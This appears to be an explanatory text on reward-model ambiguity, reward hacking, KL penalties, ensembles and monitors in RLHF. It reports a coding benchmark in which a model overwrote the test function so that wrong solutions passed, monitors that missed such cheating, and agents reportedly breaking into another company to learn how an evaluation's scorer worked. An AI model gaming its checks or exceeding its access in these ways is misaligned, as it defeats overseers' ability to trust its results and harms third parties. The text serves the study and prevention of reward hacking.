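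A shorter description requires fewer expert labels. Covering every combination of the D numbers in a description, in steps of a tenth, takes about 10^D examples, which is 100 for two numbers and ten billion for ten.

A small set of labels can therefore correct misleading feedback, as well as break ties, if the errors are regular enough. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are hard to check because they concern the expert's answers to all prompts, and the developer has only a few of those answers.

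### An auxiliary reward chosen by held-out success

A reward for correct answers can be free of errors and still fail to distinguish sound methods from lucky ones. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions by writing short programs that search a table. For the question of which nation won the most silver medals, the correct answer is the United States, which also won the most gold medals and ranked first in the table. A program that looks for the nation with the most gold medals, or the one ranked first, therefore gets the right answer and the full reward of 1.

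Such a program will usually fail on other tables. Agarwal and colleagues use this failure to learn an auxiliary reward that only programs with the right answer receive. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the program's length and how many names it shares with the question. At each step, the model shifts towards the programs that the auxiliary reward favours. The method then calculates how different weights would have changed the model's success on held-out questions after that step, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The learned reward favoured shorter programs that shared more names with the question.

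Unlike the held-out comparisons in the length and correctness example, the held-out tables differ from the training tables, so they can separate programs that a single table leaves tied. The method would fail if the nation with the most gold medals also had the most silver in every table.

The auxiliary reward produced modest gains. In one test, an agent received directions through a maze but earned a reward for reaching the goal by any route. Adding the auxiliary reward raised its success rate in new mazes from 69.8% to 74.5%, while an agent trained only on the correct routes reached 92.6%. All three agents succeeded in nearly every training maze. On WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about tables, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.1%, and about a third of this increase came from a better search for programs.

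The problem with these benchmarks still arises when developers train language models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, because a faulty derivation can earn that reward too. One common remedy is to judge the individual steps of a solution, which adds new labels instead of relying on held-out success.

### When the right candidate is missing

A question can separate only the reward functions that the learner represents. Suppose one candidate still rewards correctness and the other length, but the annotator cares about a confident tone. If the short correct answers happen to sound more confident than the long wrong ones, the annotator's choices will favour the correctness candidate. After two choices, that candidate's probability is 98.8%, and the expected information from another such question has fallen from 0.53 bits to 0.03. The algorithm will then turn to other questions,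 even though neither candidate is right.

The same limit applies to the kitchen robot. Merker and colleagues' method starts from a list of candidate features, so it would never have chosen a question about the distance to the cat if nobody had listed that feature. Agarwal and colleagues' auxiliary reward can also use only the features that the researchers supplied.

Inconsistent answers sometimes reveal that a candidate is missing. If every candidate predicts a 90% majority one way or the other, the chance that 20 independent answers split evenly is less than one in 100,000 under any of them. Merker and colleagues cite earlier methods that flag human input when none of the robot's hypotheses can explain it. Such a check would miss the error in the confident-tone example, because the answers fit the correctness candidate well. Asking about a short, correct but hesitant answer could expose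 the error, but the two candidates give no particular reason to ask about one.

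## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward that is still open

In the length and correctness example, a reward model with a weight of 1.10 on each feature fits the comparisons as well as one with a weight of 2.197 on correctness alone. The choice between them matters once optimisation leads a policy to write answers unlike those annotators compared.

### How optimisation finds the errors

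Suppose developers use the reward model with equal weights, and the policy occasionally produces a wrong answer three times as long as the long answers in the data. If the length feature grows in proportion, this answer scores 3 × 1.10 = 3.30. A correct answer of ordinary length scores 2.20, so the padded wrong answer outranks everything the annotators approved, though it would score zero under the other reward model.

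Training can turn this disagreement into a tendency to write longer responses. The policy samples responses, and a few are longer than usual by chance. They score higher, so the optimiser makes them more likely, and the next batch contains even longer ones. The two reward models differ by 1.10 points on a long wrong answer from the original range and by 3.30 on the padded one, so each round moves the policy towards responses on which the models disagree more. The reward doesn't correct this drift, because only one of the two models supplies the scores.

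Selecting high-scoring responses also favours those whose scores are inflated by error, even when the error is random. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores on average 1.97 above the mean, of which 1.58 comes from quality. If the policy moves to unfamiliar responses and the error's standard deviation rises to 2, the gain in score doubles to 3.95, but the part that comes from quality halves to 0.79.

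True quality still rises in this calculation. It falls only when the policy gives up quality to increase its reward through the error, as Tien and colleagues' robot arm did when it spun at high speed instead of reaching for its target.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Leo Gao and colleagues later found that the gap between a reward model's score and a gold reward model's score grows predictably with the amount of optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that true quality also rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation, sometimes before training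 has completed one pass through the data.

### Why a low average error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution produces a policy with regret below L when optimised. They measure error as a share of the true reward's range, and regret as the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies.

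Their first result sounds reassuring. If the data cover every possible action in every state, some ε is small enough to make them safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · (smallest probability in the data) · L,

where γ is the discount and the range of returns runs from the worst policy's to the best policy's. This bound is tight to within a factor of √2. The trouble is the smallest probability. Everything before it comes to at most 0.71, so if the rarest response makes up a millionth of the data and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the average error must stay below 0.00000007 of the reward's range. No test set could confirm that.

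One of their examples shows what goes wrong above the bound. Developers train a chatbot's reward model to reward refusals of dangerous requests and penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose this style makes up one in 10,000 training examples, a refusal is worth 1 and a harmful answer 0. A reward model that scores the emoji style 2 but is right about everything else has an average error of 0.0002. The policy that maximises this reward model's score always gives harmful answers in emoji style, so it has the largest possible regret.

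Adding more emoji examples would fix this case but might leave another style rare. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state, every data distribution is unsafe. For example, with 100 harmful styles, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe even if no real training run would produce it. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in plain English might well penalise the emoji version too, if its pretrained features represent the two similarly. Lukas Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leave open how many practical failures their analysis explains. But they assume the feedback is correct, so their theorems show that a gap in coverage alone can cause reward hacking.

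### When one reward can safely replace another

Could a reward function be wrong but still safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′),

where J1 and J2 are a policy's expected returns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, raising one return can never lower the other.

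They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Whenever this proxy ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set is worth at least as much.

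Once the robot can act at random, the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both reward functions, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every random mixture of actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

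The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and the policies with equal return under one reward function lie on a flat surface. If two reward functions have different surfaces through the same point, the surfaces cross, and some policies between them are better than the policy at that point under one function and worse under the other. Considering only policies close to the optimum doesn't avoid this, because the surfaces also cross within any small region.

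So if the data leave open candidate rewards that differ by more than the harmless changes Skalse and Abate identified, some change in policy will score better under one candidate and worse under another. The equal-weight and correctness-only reward models are an example. The exception is a finite set of policies, for which useful unhackable proxies always exist. This exception covers a developer choosing among ten saved policies, but not an optimiser that adjusts probabilities continuously.

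The definition covers only whether hacking is possible, not how likely or harmful it is. Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards as aids to training policies, not as specifications to maximise, but say that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose a weaker definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces lower true reward than the base policy earned. If the cleaning robot learns to clean only the attic, that is hacking if its base policy cleaned two rooms, but not if it cleaned each room 30% of the time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this weaker definition to prove, under its assumptions, that its corrected reward functions are not hackable.

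### The KL penalty as a hedge

A developer who cannot resolve the ambiguity can still limit how much it affects the policy. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose the reference model writes the padded wrong answer 0.1% of the time and the ordinary correct one otherwise. The equal-weight reward model scores the padded answer 1.10 points higher. The padded answer's probability rises to only 0.9% with β = 0.5, but to 98% with β = 0.1.

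The penalty would apply equally to a rare but excellent answer with that score, so Eisenstein and colleagues regard the penalty as a complement to better reward models.

How much protection a limit on KL divergence from the reference model gives depends on the distribution of reward errors. If the errors under the reference model are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, they can raise the average reward of a policy at a KL divergence of K by at most σ√(2K). At a divergence of 1.8, roughly that of best-of-16 sampling, this is 1.9σ. But if a few rare responses have enormous errors, even a small divergence can allow a large false gain. For example, if one response in a million has a score 100 points too high, moving 1% of the probability to it adds one point of false reward on average, at a divergence of only 0.08.

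Lukas Fluri and colleagues also show that, with full coverage and a small enough error, a regularised policy will do better than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy wasn't already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty combined. But in the standard setting for language models, where annotators compare responses generated by the reference model, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that the reference model generates rarely enough.

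The penalty grows slowly as a response becomes rarer, while the evidence about it shrinks quickly. With β = 0.1 and all other responses scored equally, a response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries needs a false bonus of 0.69 to reach a probability of one half. A response it gives once in a million tries needs 1.38. The bonus only has to double, but comparisons that include the response become about 1,000 times rarer.

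### Pessimism across several candidates

Instead of trusting one reward model, developers can train several and be cautious where they disagree. For an ensemble of M reward models, common rules are

mean: (r_1 + … + r_M)/M
minimum: the lowest of r_1, …, r_M
mean minus standard deviation: (mean of the scores) − (standard deviation of the scores).

All of these ways of combining the reward models' scores except the mean require the models to have the same free constant for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues centred the scores first.

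In the running example, the two candidates give the padded wrong answer 3.30 and 0. The mean is 1.65, below the 2.20 that both give the correct answer, so averaging prevents this hack. If the wrong answer grows to five times the ordinary length, its mean rises to 2.75 and it again scores higher than the correct answer. The minimum stays at zero however long the answer gets, and so does the mean minus the standard deviation, which equals the minimum when there are only two models.

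The low-quantile rule from the work on anchor labels is similar. If a Gaussian reward model gives a response a mean of r and a spread of s, the score at quantile p is

r + s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At the 16th percentile this is about r − s.

The formula resembles the ensemble rule, but the Gaussian model's spread is meant to measure how much people disagree about a response, whereas an ensemble's spread measures how much the prediction depends on the training run. A divisive joke should get a wide spread even if every training run produces the same prediction for it. A model that extrapolates badly may also predict a narrow spread for a strange response, and the quantile then won't show that the prediction is unreliable.

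### What ensembles achieved

Eisenstein and colleagues grouped the reward models whose seeds they had varied into ensembles of five. Some ensembles used models from one pretraining run that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and others used one model from each of five pretraining runs. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. For best-of-n sampling, the table shows how often the selected response scored higher than a response from the policy without selection. The ensembles in the table use the mean of their five models' rewards.

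| Task and reward model size | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, best of 32, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
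| Assistant, best of 32, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles did best in every row. On summaries, though, five 770-million-parameter models did no better than a single 3-billion-parameter model, which has fewer parameters in total. The rule for combining scores made little difference. For the largest summary models with different pretraining, the mean reached 90.0%, while the two more cautious rules, the mean minus the standard deviation and the minimum, reached 89.5% and 88.3%. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only with small summary models. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out errors that differed between models.

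Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the reward models because it moved the policy much further from its starting point. The next table shows the larger judge's average score for summaries, again with ensembles that use the mean. A lower KL weight allows more optimisation.

| Reward model size | KL weight | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
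| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

When a weaker KL penalty lowers the judge's score, the policy has started to exploit the reward model. At 220 million parameters, this happened with the single model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble. At 770 million, it happened with all but the pretraining ensemble. At 3 billion, it happened with none of them, and the two ensembles scored about the same at equal KL weights, although Eisenstein and colleagues report that pretraining ensembles gave the better trade-off between reward and divergence.

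The judge may also have overrated the policies, because it was trained on the same preferences as the models it was judging. Comparisons by PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those preferences, showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning. Ensembles still beat single models on both tasks.

### The hacks that survived

Averaging the scores of several reward models can't remove an error that all of them share. In the assistant task's data, about 8% of preferred responses and about 8% of rejected ones were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the responses from three of the five single-model policies and from the policy trained on the ensemble. Under the ensemble, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In the factual-support task, policies learned to write short summaries with few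 numbers. Ensembles brought only small gains, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but too little far from the training data. Suppose five reward models differ only in the weight they give to length, with weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. For an answer ten times the ordinary length, their length scores range from 9 to 13, a wider spread than at ordinary length. But the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 0.96 for each unit of length. Subtracting the standard deviation would discourage length only if the standard deviation of the weights exceeded their mean, which would require the models to nearly disagree about whether length is good at all.

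Coste and colleagues were more favourable in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), arguing that ensembles are an effective remedy. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, that study used synthetic preference labels, whereas their own labels came from people. A synthetic set-up tests whether reward models can recover what another model computes. If the model that supplies the labels also judges the results, and it scores padded answers higher, then padding counts as quality and the experiment can't reveal it as an error the reward models share.

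The two studies also measured optimisation differently. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and divergence during a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL weight, and point out that a policy in mid-run may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its current divergence. Such a policy has had less opportunity to find the reward model's errors. Both differences make Coste and colleagues' test easier for an ensemble to pass, though neither suggests that their result is wrong.

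Earlier evidence was mixed as well. Gleave and Irving reported negative results for reward model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. The comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds supports their suspicion, but some reward hacks persist even when the ensemble's members are pretrained separately.

### Is hacking mainly ambiguity or mainly misspecification?

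Some researchers think "hacking" is the wrong word. In their view, the policy has correctly found the maximum of the reward it was given, and the reward is at fault. Patching each exploit as it appears can't work for long, because more capable policies search more widely and longer tasks offer more ways to score without doing the work. The policy can also query the reward model without limit, while the reward model has only a limited number of human judgments to learn from.

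That argument is framed in terms of misspecification, but much of its reasoning concerns ambiguity from missing information rather than misleading feedback. If the feedback doesn't establish how to score a new kind of response, several reward functions remain possible, but the policy is trained as though one of them were certain.

Wang and colleagues also use "misspecification" broadly, for any reward that fails to preserve the true order of preferences. Their own explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis, is that a reward combines many human concerns into one number, so very different behaviours get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one might both get the top score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce, and repeated training can lead the policy and its evaluator to develop the same blind spots.

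This tie is between behaviours that maximise the same reward function, whereas the tie in an underdetermined reward model is between reward functions that fit the same dataset. The two can occur together, as when a reward model scores both proofs equally because its comparisons never distinguished them. More comparisons would help only in that case. A program that checks the final answer gives both proofs the same score by design.

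The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. The gains from pretraining ensembles show that some hacks depended on errors that varied with the seed, so the preference data didn't make them inevitable. Even the models' shared preference for lists may result from ambiguity in the data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour them, and the models may have inherited the preference from similar pretraining. Length is harder to classify. Preferred summaries were slightly longer, but the data contained few comparisons at the lengths the policy reached.

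Another test is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses, which should correct errors from extrapolation but not errors from mistaken annotators. Wang and colleagues describe work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining reward models on fresh feedback slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each round. This is consistent with a mixture of the two kinds of error, where the first rounds fill gaps in coverage and a more persistent error remains, though diminishing returns could also have other causes.

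Sometimes the reward omits information that already exists. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody needed more comparisons to know that breaking into another company was unacceptable, but a scorer that checks only results can't take that into account.

### A loophole in a coding task

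In a benchmark built around a deliberate loophole, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to solve medium and hard programming problems from the website Leetcode. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could define its own run_tests() and overwrite the real one. Before training, the model overwrote the function or tried to in 0.09% of its answers.

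In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. When these models were evaluated later, 79% of their answers were wrong solutions that passed only the tests the models had written themselves. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

The researchers then compared ways of preventing this, with three training runs for each. A monitor flagged suspected cheating. One method subtracted 3 points from flagged answers, and the other, screening, left them out of the update. The monitors were a perfect check against the real tests, versions of that check with errors added, a probe (a small classifier that read the model's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

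| Monitor | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| Language model judge | Largely prevented cheating, but solved fewer problems | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

With the perfect check, models trained with either intervention also programmed better than models trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who have no firm explanation for it. They also tried inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. It gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs.

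A tiny penalty for cheating wouldn't have been enough. It would break the tie on problems the model can solve, where an honest solution and a cheating one both earn 3.5 points. But on problems the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.5 points and cheating earns 3.5, so the penalty has to exceed 3 points.

If a monitor misses one cheat in ten, cheating earns an average of 0.8, because a caught cheat earns 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5. That is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and one of the three penalty runs with a 90% accurate monitor did learn to cheat. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points to make cheating the worse choice. Overall accuracy doesn't determine the outcome, though, since the probe did better with only 80% accuracy during training, perhaps because it also detected early signs of cheating.

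These results fit misspecification. The reward was a fixed program with no learned weights, so different seeds or an ensemble of identical checkers would have changed nothing. The correction that worked carried new information about the solution and was large enough to reverse the order of the scores. The benchmark can't show how often hacks of learned reward models have the same cause, since the researchers built the flaw into the reward.

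Replacing the perfect check with a learned monitor brings the ambiguity back. The language model judge was less accurate on long answers, and in one run the policy's answers grew much longer than usual, so the judge missed more cheating. In runs where the policy learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to establish that the policies had learned to evade the monitors, but a monitor trained on one set of answers is subject to the same distribution shift as any reward model once a policy optimises against it.
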